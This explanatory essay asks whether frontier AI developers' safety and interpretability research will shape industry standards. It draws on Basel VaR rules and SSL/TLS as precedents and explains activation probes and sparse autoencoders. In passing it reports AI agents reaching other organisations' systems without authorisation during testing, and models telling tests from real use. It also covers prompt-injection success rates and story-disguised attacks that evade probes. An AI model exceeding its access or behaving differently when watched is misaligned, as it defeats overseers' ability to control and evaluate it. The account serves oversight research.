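# Will interpretability and safety research from frontier AI companies shape industry safety standards?

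## Frontier AI developers, their safety research and the kinds of standard

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. At the end of 2026 only a handful of companies fit that description, and they publish much of the research on how to make such models safe. Whether their research becomes the standard for the whole industry, including companies that did none of it, depends partly on what the research consists of and partly on what "standard" means, which can be anything from a shared habit to an act of parliament.

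A model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During training, a computer runs the model on enormous amounts of data and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to improve the results. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes between input and output. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* defines alignment as how well a model sticks to the goal its makers intended. Nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Axios that developers are "sort of growing it", so anyone who wants to know what a model will do has to test it or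 examine its internal computations.

Common standards became an urgent question in 2026. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic (models that carry out tasks by themselves, with tools such as a web browser) reached other organisations' computer systems without authorisation. This happened during testing, before any customer had the agents, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out. Then, on 30 November, senior figures at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for rules or limits within hours of each other, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. One of that day's statements, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, complains that the company increasingly makes serious safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals work to comparable standards. It adds that OpenAI paused training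 and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

### Who the frontier developers are

Three American companies lead frontier AI development: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose AI division is Google DeepMind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, combines many test results into a single capability index. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied at the top of the index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon closer to them than any Gemini model had been since February. The order rarely lasts, and all three companies released new flagship models within ten days in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude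 Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different index, from the firm Artificial Analysis.

Beyond these three, which developers count as frontier is a matter of judgement. Microsoft, Meta and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Baidu all build large models, and some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download ("open-weight" models). Mantell and Stewart estimate that the best open-weight model is about six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. By that estimate, a standard that bound only the leading developers would cover a given level of cybersecurity capability for roughly half a year before a developer outside the standard offered the same level.

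Legislators have not settled the boundary either. The Australian government, which plans to legislate on frontier AI, describes it as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability". It has not yet given a threshold for deciding which companies this covers, according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Piper Alderman.

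### Why the research happens inside these companies

The first reason is access. Customers of a closed model see only the text that goes in and comes out. Only the developer can read the activations, watch training as it happens, or train a second version on different data to see what changes. Some of the models that most need study aren't on sale. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes that companies bring in outside evaluators with "employee-like" access, which suggests that outsiders ordinarily get much less. Researchers elsewhere freely study the internals of open-weight models, but those models are less capable than the frontier models.

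The second reason is computing power. Developers have announced data centre investments worth hundreds of billions of dollars, according to the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations. A safety experiment that involves training a frontier model, or running one many thousands of times, uses the same machines, which universities don't have.

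Axios found that every frontier developer now has a team whose job is to work out what its own AI is doing. Anthropic says it recently moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Even if the company's figure is only roughly right, few outside research groups could match that shift of staff.

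A weakness of this arrangement is that federal regulation in the United States is very light and companies decide for themselves when to report worrying behaviour in a model. Outsiders mostly see the safety research that a developer chooses to publish.

### Four kinds of safety research

**Capability tests** examine what a model can do when pushed, while **behaviour tests** examine what it tends to do. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models might help someone create a biological weapon. All three then released them with stronger protections (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). Developers also bring in third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test their models or check their safety claims. For Claude Fable 5.2, these included the UK's AI Security Institute and the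 research organisation METR, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. However, the 2026 edition of the safety report warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed.

**Safeguards.** These measures stop misuse or limit the damage when a model goes wrong. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, put filters around it, or monitor it in use. Chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts, is also a safeguard. Each measure can miss things, so developers normally combine several. Anthropic, for example, sells one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards and is open to any paying subscriber. Claude Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and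 goes mainly to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Safeguards also block some legitimate requests, though TecAdmin reports Anthropic's claim that the new Fable blocks about 55% fewer of these than the previous one.

Interpretability researchers explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. In December 2025 Google DeepMind released what was then the largest open set of interpretability tools. Its researchers look for, among other things, gaps between the reasoning a model communicates and its internal state. Interpretability is attractive because behaviour tests can't show such a gap if the model's outputs look fine, but much of its promise is still unrealised. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September that auditing a model's alignment "is starting to get really hard" and that his field would need new techniques, for instance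 ones based on interpretability.

**Risk policies.** A developer also has to decide what to do with the results. Anthropic, for example, has introduced an experimental 14-day wait after it trains a new model, during which staff may not use that model for capabilities research on the next one. A frontier safety framework is a fuller policy, published by a company, on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. At least 12 companies had one by late 2025. Risk policies seem the easiest of the four kinds to turn into a standard because they are already written as rules. An interpretability result starts as a finding about one model, which somebody must first turn into a repeatable procedure.

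### Five kinds of standard

For a company, the practical difference between one kind of standard and another is what happens if it takes no notice.

A *de facto standard* is a practice that most of an industry follows although no body has required it. The system card, a report that a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests and safeguards, began as one, and a company that skipped it risked its reputation but not a fine. Since January 2026, a California law known as SB 53 has required frontier developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. A system card can meet that requirement, and large developers that publish nothing face civil penalties. Practices that no law requires are still enforced only by pressure from staff, customers and the press. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices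 persuaded them to join, and that the other companies soon become "much more interested" in those practices. He gives no numbers, though, and has an interest in telling the story this way.

A *consensus standard* is a document that the members of a standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), agree on through its formal procedure. According to Biometric Update, such bodies turn shared principles into technical requirements, governments enforce obligations and independent evaluators verify compliance. ISO can't punish a company for ignoring one of its standards, so the company faces consequences only when a customer insists on a certificate or a government writes the standard into its rules.

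An *industry code* is a set of rules that companies write for themselves or sign up to jointly. One example is the White House Accord of September 2026. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would presumably produce more, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch it by early 2027, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. A signatory that breaks the code faces whatever penalty the members have agreed, which may be none. It could also face legal action. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* mentions the argument that the US Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that fail to live up to public promises. That argument would not apply to a company that never signed, because it made no such promise. Google and Meta, for instance, had not joined the ten AI companies behind the "Paris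 call" when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* appeared. Signatories to the call agree to develop and follow common technical standards.

A *code of practice* sets out one accepted way of meeting a legal duty. The European Union has one for general-purpose AI models under its AI Act. A company can legally decline to follow the code, but it must then satisfy the regulator that it meets the duty another way. This gives companies a strong practical reason to follow the code, since it is the only option whose outcome they can predict.

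The last kind of standard is the *legal requirement*, which applies whether or not a company agrees with it. Australia's plan of November 2026 would require any frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country to allow independent evaluation of its models, report incidents rapidly and publish a safety framework. A new regulator would enforce this with "significant penalties", but Parliament has no draft bill yet.

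A practice can move from one category to another. Bengio and colleagues report that most AI risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices compulsory.

### Processes, test methods and pass marks

The five kinds of standard differ in how binding they are. Standards also differ in content, which doesn't depend in any fixed way on how binding they are. For example, a voluntary code can be more exact than a statute.

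Some standards, such as the White House Accord, prescribe a management process. Signatories promise internal controls over their models, a team to run the controls, an external auditor to evaluate both, and a board committee to oversee all of this. An auditor can check each commitment, but none of them specifies which tests a company must run on a model or how dangerous a model may be.

Other standards specify a test method, so that two testers who examine the same model get comparable results. The details matter a good deal. Take prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2025 that attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time. Suppose, for simplicity, that each try has the same independent chance of success, *p*. The chance of at least one success in ten is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, and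 for that to equal one half, *p* must be about 0.067, or 7%. So the same model has a failure rate of 7% or 50% depending on how many tries the method allows. (Real attackers learn from their failures, so the true relation is messier.)

A pass mark is the result that a model must reach. If a regulator set a ceiling of 10% on successful attacks, the model in this example would pass under a one-try method and fail badly under a ten-try method, so a pass mark means little until people agree on the method. It is also common to have a method but no pass mark. OpenAI proposes that developers base shared capability thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. It has published its own progress on this measure, but its proposal names no value at which a developer would have to stop. Choosing a value means deciding how much risk is acceptable, which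 researchers can inform but cannot decide for everyone else.

Safety research can therefore influence one kind of standard without influencing another. Risk policies translate fairly directly into process standards, while interpretability would most naturally be used as a test method. A process standard could bind every frontier developer without requiring any of them to examine a model's internals.

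## What it means for research to shape a standard

A company's research can resemble an industry standard without having shaped it. The company may have followed an early draft of the standard. Its researchers and the people who wrote the standard may have read the same older work or reacted to the same accident. Anyone who claims that the research shaped the standard needs evidence beyond the resemblance.

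### Four tests of influence

The easiest test of whether research shaped a standard is whether the research came first, which can be checked from the dates. Passing this test is only weak evidence of influence, because a great deal of research comes before any standard.

A better test is whether someone can trace a connection from the research to the standard's wording or to the people who wrote it. That connection might be a citation, a borrowed definition or a committee member who used to work for the company.

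The standard must also change what companies do, including companies that did none of the research. If companies ignore it, or if it describes what all of them already did, the research has changed little beyond the text of the standard.

The hardest test is difference, meaning whether the standard would have been different without the research. Nobody can observe this directly, but successive drafts give some evidence. Many standards bodies publish a draft, collect comments and then publish a revised text with reasons. If a requirement appears only after companies submitted their research, and the body gives that research as its reason, the evidence of influence is about as strong as it can be. Frontier safety frameworks, the nearest AI parallel, suit this kind of comparison because companies publish them under their own names.

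### Vocabulary, method and pass mark

Research can influence a standard's wording, its method or its pass mark, and these are very different achievements. For example, researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on a model's activations to detect whether some property, such as deception, is present. A regulator who tells developers to "consider interpretability evidence" has adopted some of the field's vocabulary, and a developer could comply by adding a paragraph to its system card. A regulator who specifies which activations to read, what data to train the probe on and which questions to ask the model has adopted a method. The regulator would set a pass mark by also requiring the probe to catch 95 out of every 100 deceptive answers.

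Vocabulary spreads most easily because adopting a term takes almost no effort. It has some effect, since people tend to look for risks they can name. But claims that company research "shaped" a standard often rest on shared vocabulary alone, in which case readers can learn very little from them about what developers have to do.

### The case for a yes, in five premises

The four tests look back at a standard that already exists. Most of the AI standards in question don't exist yet, so the case for expecting company research to shape them rests on five premises:

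1. The research yields methods definite enough to require, with results that don't depend on who runs the test.
2. Other developers adopt the methods, including developers that compete with the company that invented them.
3. Standards bodies or legislators write them down.
4. Somebody other than the developer can check compliance.
5. The standard covers enough developers. How many is enough depends on the danger: if a single careless developer could cause the harm, nearly all of them have to be inside.

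Moderate doubts about each premise add up. If each of the five premises independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be 0.8^5, or about 33%. The joint chance would be higher in practice because the premises aren't independent. A definite method, for instance, is also easier to adopt, write down and check.

The premises aren't all necessary either. A legislator can require a method that no rival has adopted, and a *de facto* standard can spread without legislation. The premises may also all hold for one kind of research but not for another.

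### RiskMetrics and the Basel rules

In one precedent from banking, a company published its own method for measuring market risk, the risk of losing money because prices move, and regulators soon built a similar method into their rules. A large bank holds thousands of bonds, currencies and options, and its managers want one figure for their combined risk. One such figure is value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a small, stated probability over a stated period. A bank with a 99% ten-day VaR of $7 million has an estimated 1% chance of losing more than $7 million over the next ten trading days.

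*History of Value-at-Risk* (Holton, 2002) traces RiskMetrics to a system that J.P. Morgan built for itself in the late 1980s. Each trading unit reported daily how sensitive its positions were to several hundred risk factors, such as interest rates and exchange rates. The bank combined these reports with a covariance matrix, a table of how much each factor varies and how much the factors move together, to calculate a single risk figure for the whole firm. Clients who saw the system at a conference in 1993 asked to buy it. J.P. Morgan was not a software company, so in October 1994 it published the method instead, along with free data that it updated daily, and sent staff to several cities to promote it.

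The regulators were the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision (Basle is an older spelling of Basel), whose members are central banks and bank supervisors from the leading economies. Its recommendations are not law, but member countries are expected to turn them into law. The committee's *Amendment to the capital accord to incorporate market risks*, issued on 4 January 1996, let banks calculate how much capital they needed against market risk using either a standard formula or their own VaR models.

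The criteria for a bank's own model appear in the Basle Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996). The bank had to calculate VaR every day, at 99%, for a ten-day period, with at least one year of past data. To see what that produces, take a portfolio worth $100 million whose value has a daily standard deviation of 1%, or $1 million. Assume that daily changes follow a normal distribution with an average of zero, and that each day is independent of the last. In a normal distribution, 1% of outcomes fall more than 2.326 standard deviations below the average. Over ten independent days the standard deviation grows by the square root of ten, so

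VaR = 2.326 × $1 million × √10 ≈ $7.36 million.

The capital charge was the higher of the previous day's VaR and three times the average VaR of the last sixty business days. If this bank's VaR had been steady, the charge would have been about $22.1 million.

#### How RiskMetrics does on the four tests

RiskMetrics meets the priority criterion. J.P. Morgan launched it in October 1994, about six months before the Basle Committee published *An internal model-based approach to market risk capital requirements* on 21 April 1995, the consultation paper that proposed letting banks use their own models.

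The idea was much older than those dates, though. In 1980 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to require securities firms to hold enough capital to cover 30 days of losses with 95% confidence. Holton regards this as a rudimentary VaR measure, and describes how securities firms then adapted it for their own use. So companies took part of the method from one regulator, and other regulators later adopted it from them.

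The standard can be traced to J.P. Morgan only indirectly. The Basle Committee's *Proposal to issue a Supplement to the Basle Capital Accord*, from the same April 1995 package, mentions neither J.P. Morgan nor RiskMetrics. It explains that many banks had objected to the Committee's April 1993 draft, which offered only a standard formula for most market risks. They argued that their own models were far more accurate and that measuring the same risks twice would be costly. The Committee then studied several banks' models and tested them in the second half of 1994.

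The Committee may also have drawn on work by the Group of Thirty, a body of senior financiers, regulators and academics. In July 1993 the group published a report on derivatives, led by J.P. Morgan's chairman, Dennis Weatherstone. The report recommended daily valuation, VaR, stress tests and independent risk management departments. Holton thinks it may be the first published document to contain the term "value-at-risk". The Committee's 1995 criteria were closely similar, and included daily VaR, stress tests and an independent risk control unit. The similarity doesn't prove that the Committee took its criteria from the report, since a fair number of financial firms were using VaR by then.

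Practice did change. In a 1993 survey that Holton cites, 30% of 80 derivatives dealers used VaR to support their risk limits, and another 10% planned to. MSCI's *Return to RiskMetrics* says that after the launch, the model became the benchmark for measuring financial risk in a market that previously had little standardisation. The people who developed RiskMetrics wrote that account, so it is not a neutral source. But by 1997 at least eleven software vendors had built the RiskMetrics method into their products, probably because customers wanted it. It is less clear how much of that demand RiskMetrics created, because a series of large derivatives losses, including the one that brought down Barings bank in February 1995, was alarming managers at the same time.

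RiskMetrics does worst on whether it made a difference to the standard. The banks that asked to use their own models were commenting on a draft from April 1993, eighteen months before RiskMetrics launched. Holton writes that it "was not a technical breakthrough" and mostly described practices already in wide use. The discussion paper *Risk Management and Regulation* attributes the whole development of the field to an interplay of crises, banks' practices and regulation. The Committee would probably have let banks use VaR models even without RiskMetrics, but it would probably have kept to its standard formula if banks had not done their private modelling work in the 1980s. Similarly, AI developers' research as a whole could easily turn out to shape standards even if one company's famous publication makes no difference.

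#### Who set the pass mark

The banks' term, "value-at-risk" (VaR), became the standard one. "Dollars-at-risk" and "capital-at-risk" were also in use in the early 1990s but were dying out by 1996. The banks also had a large influence on the method, since the Committee let them use their own models, but the Committee set the pass mark. One of J.P. Morgan's internal measures was a one-day VaR at 95%, which comes to about $1.6 million for the $100 million portfolio. The Basel capital charge for the same portfolio is more than thirteen times that.

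Many banks complained that the multiplier of three was too high, and some argued that their models were precise enough to need no multiplier. The Basle Committee kept it, citing several reasons, including that extreme price movements are more common than a normal distribution implies ("fat tails") and that the past is not always a good guide to the future.

However, the banks won a concession on method that lowered the charge. Under the April 1995 proposal, a bank had to add up its VaR for different categories, such as interest rates and share prices, as if the worst losses would all happen at once. The final rules allowed for imperfect correlation between categories. If a bank has two portfolios in different categories, each with a VaR of $7.36 million, simple addition gives $14.7 million. If the two are uncorrelated, the combined VaR is √(7.36² + 7.36²), or $10.4 million, which is 29% lower.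 A company that loses the argument about a pass mark can therefore still get some of what it wants through the method, and people outside the field are much less likely to notice a change in method.

#### Definite, checkable and incomplete

The Basel case also shows that the premises about definite methods, checks and coverage are hard to meet. Even a published method with free data can give different answers in different software. In 1997 Marshall and Siegel, whose study Holton summarises, gave eleven software vendors the same portfolios and the same covariance matrix, and asked for the one-day 95% VaR under the RiskMetrics method. The results had a standard deviation of only 1% of the median for currency forwards, but 21% for interest rate swaps. Holton thinks any complex software has such problems and that proper validation can deal with them. That's reasonable, but a regulator who sets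 a threshold before someone has done that validation is partly testing the software.

The strongest part of the scheme was the supervisors' use of backtesting, which compares a model's predictions with what happened afterwards. A correct one-day 99% VaR should be exceeded on about 1% of days, or two or three times in a year of 250 trading days. Under the Committee's companion paper on backtesting, a bank with four or fewer breaches kept the multiplier of three, and the multiplier rose in steps to four for a bank with ten or more. A bank with an over-optimistic model therefore had to hold more capital. AI developers have no equivalent check for severe risks. A bank can test its model against 250 daily results a year, but no one would want to wait for catastrophes to test a forecast of them.

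The rules did not cover securities firms, which traded in the same markets as banks. Commenters on the 1993 draft wanted the major ones included, but the Basle Committee had no authority over them. It had tried to agree on joint rules with the international organisation of securities regulators, but the talks failed after the SEC calculated that the leading proposal might cut capital requirements for American securities firms by 70% or more. In 1995 the Committee could only hope that securities regulators would read its proposals with interest.

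#### What 2008 showed

The financial crisis exposed weaknesses that the Committee had known about in 1996, when it noted that a short observation period could produce a very low risk figure if the period was unusually calm. The years before the crisis were unusually calm. Suppose the bank in the example had measured its daily standard deviation of 1% in those years, and the true figure then tripled. Its ten-day VaR would rise to $22.1 million, exactly the capital it held, so the multiplier would leave no margin for anything else. In the United States, the typical daily movement in share prices was well over three times as large in the autumn of 2008 as in 2006.

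VaR also has a more basic limitation. It does not measure the size of losses beyond the threshold. A portfolio that loses $50 million with a probability of 0.5% over ten days, and otherwise loses nothing, has a 99% VaR of zero because the chance of any loss is below 1%. A bank could hold many such positions and look safe.

In July 2009 the Committee acknowledged that its 1996 framework had missed some key risks, and it made banks add a second VaR, calculated with data from a period of market stress. In 2016 it replaced VaR with expected shortfall as the basis of the capital charge for banks that use their own models. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst cases, here the worst 2.5%. For the portfolio just described, one fifth of those cases bring a loss of $50 million and the rest bring none, so the expected shortfall is $10 million. Under a normal distribution the change would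 hardly matter, because expected shortfall at 97.5% is 2.338 standard deviations and VaR at 99% is 2.326. It matters when extreme losses are more likely than a normal distribution implies, which had been the problem.

An October 2015 article in *Risk Magazine*, which DMRRA lists, called the switch "wrongheaded and potentially dangerous", though it said the change might have a benefit. Supervisors still use VaR for backtesting, because it is easier to count the days on which losses crossed a line than to verify an average of rare events. The measure that best captures a risk may not be the easiest one to check, and AI regulators will probably have to choose between the two as well.

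The new rules also reversed part of what the banks had won in the 1990s. According to *Minimum capital requirements for market risk*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, the rules limit how far hedging and diversification can reduce required capital, and require every bank to calculate the standard formula, even if it has permission to use its own model.

A widely shared method can create a new risk. Bob Litzenberger of Goldman Sachs, whom Holton quotes, worried that when markets became volatile, every firm's VaR would rise at once and they would all reduce their positions together, putting pressure on prices. Holton thought the danger was smaller than in the 1987 stock market crash, because in many markets some firms would be selling while others bought. A comparable worry for AI is that if every developer relies on the same test, they will all miss the problems it doesn't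 detect.

### SSL and TLS

Netscape made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, and shoppers needed a safe way to send credit card numbers through it. Its engineers designed Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), a protocol, or set of rules for how two computers exchange messages. The browser and the website's server first agree on an encryption method. The server then proves its identity with a digital certificate, and the two sides establish a secret key that they use to encrypt everything that follows. Netscape released version 2 in 1995 and version 3 in 1996. In January 1999 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that writes the internet's technical standards, published its own version as Transport Layer Security (TLS) 1.0.

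The evidence of influence is far stronger for SSL 3.0 than for RiskMetrics. Netscape's SSL 3.0 preceded TLS 1.0 by more than two years. The TLS 1.0 specification, RFC 2246, states that it is based on SSL 3.0 and describes the differences as not dramatic. Computers using TLS 1.0 even identify it to each other as version 3.1, as if it were the next release of SSL. Practice changed across the industry as browser makers and website operators implemented the protocol.

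The web would surely have had some form of encryption without Netscape. Microsoft had a competing protocol by 1995, but designed it as an improvement on Netscape's SSL 2, so even the main alternative would have looked different without SSL.

Netscape lost only the vocabulary, when SSL was renamed TLS. Tim Dierks, who co-wrote the TLS specification, recalled in 2014 that the new name was part of a bargain between the companies, and that the group changed some details so that the IETF would not appear to be rubber-stamping Netscape's work. Rivals may accept a competitor's method more readily once its name is gone, so the test of trace can understate a company's influence on a standard if it relies on the standard's wording.

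### Compatibility standards and safety standards

TLS is a compatibility standard, which lets different companies' products work together, so its adoption doesn't show that good research by a leading company naturally becomes the standard. If a browser maker changed the way its product opens a secure connection, its users would find at once that they couldn't reach their bank's website, and many would switch to another browser. Nobody would need to inspect the company or fine it. Each new website that used the protocol also gave browser makers one more reason to support it.

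A safety standard doesn't enforce itself in this way. A bank that understated its VaR would have needed less capital and, on most days, would have noticed nothing wrong. A company that ignores a safety standard benefits immediately, while any harm comes later and falls largely on other people. An AI developer that skips a safety test still has a model that answers questions, and may release it sooner than a rival that ran the test.

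So somebody has to make compliance worthwhile. In the simplest case, a company that cares only about money will comply if *p* × *F* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance of being caught, *F* is the penalty and *c* is what the company saves by ignoring the standard. If skipping a test saves $20 million and the chance of being caught is 10%, the penalty has to exceed $200 million. If better checks raise the chance to 50%, a penalty of just over $40 million is enough. For a compatibility standard, *p* is close to one even without a regulator, because customers discover the fault themselves.

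The first of two qualifications is that compatibility standards enforce only the parts that have to match, and those don't always include security. For years after TLS appeared, browsers and servers kept supporting SSL 3.0 so that they could still connect to older equipment. In 2014, researchers at Google published an attack that forces a connection back to SSL 3.0 and then exploits a flaw in it. The IETF prohibited SSL 3.0 the following year.

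The other is that regulators can design a safety standard that companies have their own reasons to want. The Basel rules did this. A bank with a good model could avoid measuring its risks twice and benefit from diversification, so it had a motive to build the risk department and keep the records that supervisors required in return. Commenters warned the Basle Committee that a multiplier of three might remove the incentive to use models. An AI regulator could, for example, offer a faster review to developers that accept stricter testing.

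Some parts of an AI standard might also spread the way TLS did. If third-party evaluators agreed on one technical interface for running their tests, a developer with a different interface would have trouble getting its models evaluated, and customers who wanted an evaluation would notice. A requirement to examine a model's activations before release lacks this advantage, because the examination takes time and money and a customer can't tell from the model's answers whether the developer did it.

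## What interpretability research measures and how developers use it

If a regulator required developers to examine a model's activations, the developers would still have to choose a method. Interpretability researchers use several, with results ranging from a single score to a diagram of part of the model's calculation.

The methods all start from the vectors a language model computes as it processes text. The model keeps a vector of thousands of numbers for each token and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer uses the vector to compute an update, then adds that update to the vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every possible next token. Most interpretability researchers study the vectors in the middle layers, where much of the computation happens.

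Interpretability researchers usually assume that a model represents a concept, such as "this text is in French", as a direction in the space of possible vectors. If the assumption holds, they can detect the concept by measuring how far a vector points in that direction, and strengthen it by adding more of that direction to the vector. This works surprisingly often, but nobody has shown that it works for every concept.

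### Probes

To build a probe, a developer needs labelled examples. Suppose the aim is to detect requests for help with a cyberattack. Staff collect prompts, label each one as an attack or as harmless, run the model on all of them and save the activations from one layer. They then train the probe to predict the label from the activations. The simplest kind is linear:

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

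Here x is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for attacks and close to 0 for harmless prompts. The developer then picks a threshold and acts on any prompt that scores above it. For example, if w · x + b is 2, p is 0.88, so the developer would act on the prompt with a threshold of 0.8 but not with 0.9.

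A high score means that the activations resemble those of the labelled attacks. It doesn't prove that the model uses this information, which may be present without affecting the output. The probe may also have learned the wrong property. If the attacks in the training data were longer than the harmless prompts, the probe could be measuring length.

Public versions of Gemini already use probes to screen prompts for cyberattack requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the Google DeepMind research behind them. A developer could instead have a second language model read every prompt, but that may double the cost of the service. A probe adds only a small calculation to the activations Gemini already computes, which the team estimates is more than 10,000 times cheaper.

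The main difficulty was long prompts. A basic probe scores every token and takes the average. Suppose an attack of 200 tokens scores +4 per token, and ordinary computer code scores −1. On its own, the attack averages +4 and the probe detects it. If the attacker hides it among ordinary code in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average falls to about −1, the same as harmless code. In the Google DeepMind tests, a linear probe that averaged this way missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts.

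Taking the highest-scoring token instead of the average solves that problem but causes more false alarms on long prompts. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a high score, a prompt of 900,000 harmless tokens would set off a false alarm about 59% of the time. One probe of this type missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. The researchers got better results with a probe that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged about 1% of the harmless long prompts.

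That probe did much worse against disguised attacks. When the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each attack as part of a story, the probe missed 42% of them, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed when it read the prompts itself. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. They got better results by having the probe classify the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to a language model. This combination made slightly fewer errors than the language model alone at roughly one fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

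When choosing the probe's threshold, the team gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, because nearly all of Gemini's users are harmless. That is reasonable for a product, but a regulator more worried about a single successful attack might well weight the errors differently and get a different threshold for the same probe.

The Gemini probes are meant to detect misuse by people, and human experts can label an attack fairly reliably. A probe for deception by the model itself is harder to build, because the developer needs examples in which the model is known to be deceiving someone. Researchers can instruct or train a model to deceive and record its activations, but those activations may differ from those of a model that deceives on its own.

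### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what somebody has decided to look for. Researchers developed the sparse autoencoder (SAE) to discover a model's concepts without labels. An activation vector has thousands of numbers but probably represents many more concepts than that, so a single number rarely corresponds to one concept. The SAE converts the vector into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero at any one time, and then tries to rebuild the original vector from that list:

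f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)
x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, f is the list of features and x̂ is the rebuilt vector. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the features, and λ sets its weight. Suppose λ = 0.1. A set of features with an error of 0.5 and a total activity of 10 scores 1.5, while a set with an error of 0.9 and an activity of 4 scores 1.3. Training minimizes the score, so it selects the second set, which is less active but also less accurate. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues redesigned the SAE to reduce the penalty's side effects in an earlier Google DeepMind paper, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*.

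The features come without names, so researchers look at the text that activates each one most strongly and write a label that seems to fit, often with a language model's help. *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, reports feature labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Each label is a hypothesis about what the feature responds to. The guilt label doesn't show that the model feels guilt, or that the feature responds only to guilt.

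For a while SAEs were the most popular tool in the field. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that had invested heavily in SAEs, tested whether they were useful for a task outside interpretability itself. The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts, including those with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get round a model's training to refuse. The team expected SAEs to have an advantage because a classifier built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data, and so should cope better with unfamiliar prompts.

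The researchers used the 9-billion-weight version of Gemma 2, one of Google's open-weight models. They trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with two jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some of the harmless prompts looked harmful, such as those that repeated a dangerous request but asked the model only to put it in capital letters.

Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 features could fit it and also handled new prompts of the same type, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's rebuilt vectors instead of the originals also did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts, which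 suggests that the SAE had lost some of the relevant information.

Smith and colleagues did find one good use for SAEs. They used SAE features to find and remove accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. Removing them slightly favoured the linear probes in the comparison, since the probes might otherwise have learned those differences. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods without SAEs could detect such patterns about as well. Two of its five authors also worked on the Google DeepMind comparison, so the papers aren't fully independent.

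Neither paper could check the features against the model's true concepts, because nobody knows what those are. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead tested SAEs on artificial data built from known features. The SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. A real model's activations may be easier or harder to decompose than artificial data, but a method that finds so few known features can't support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous one.

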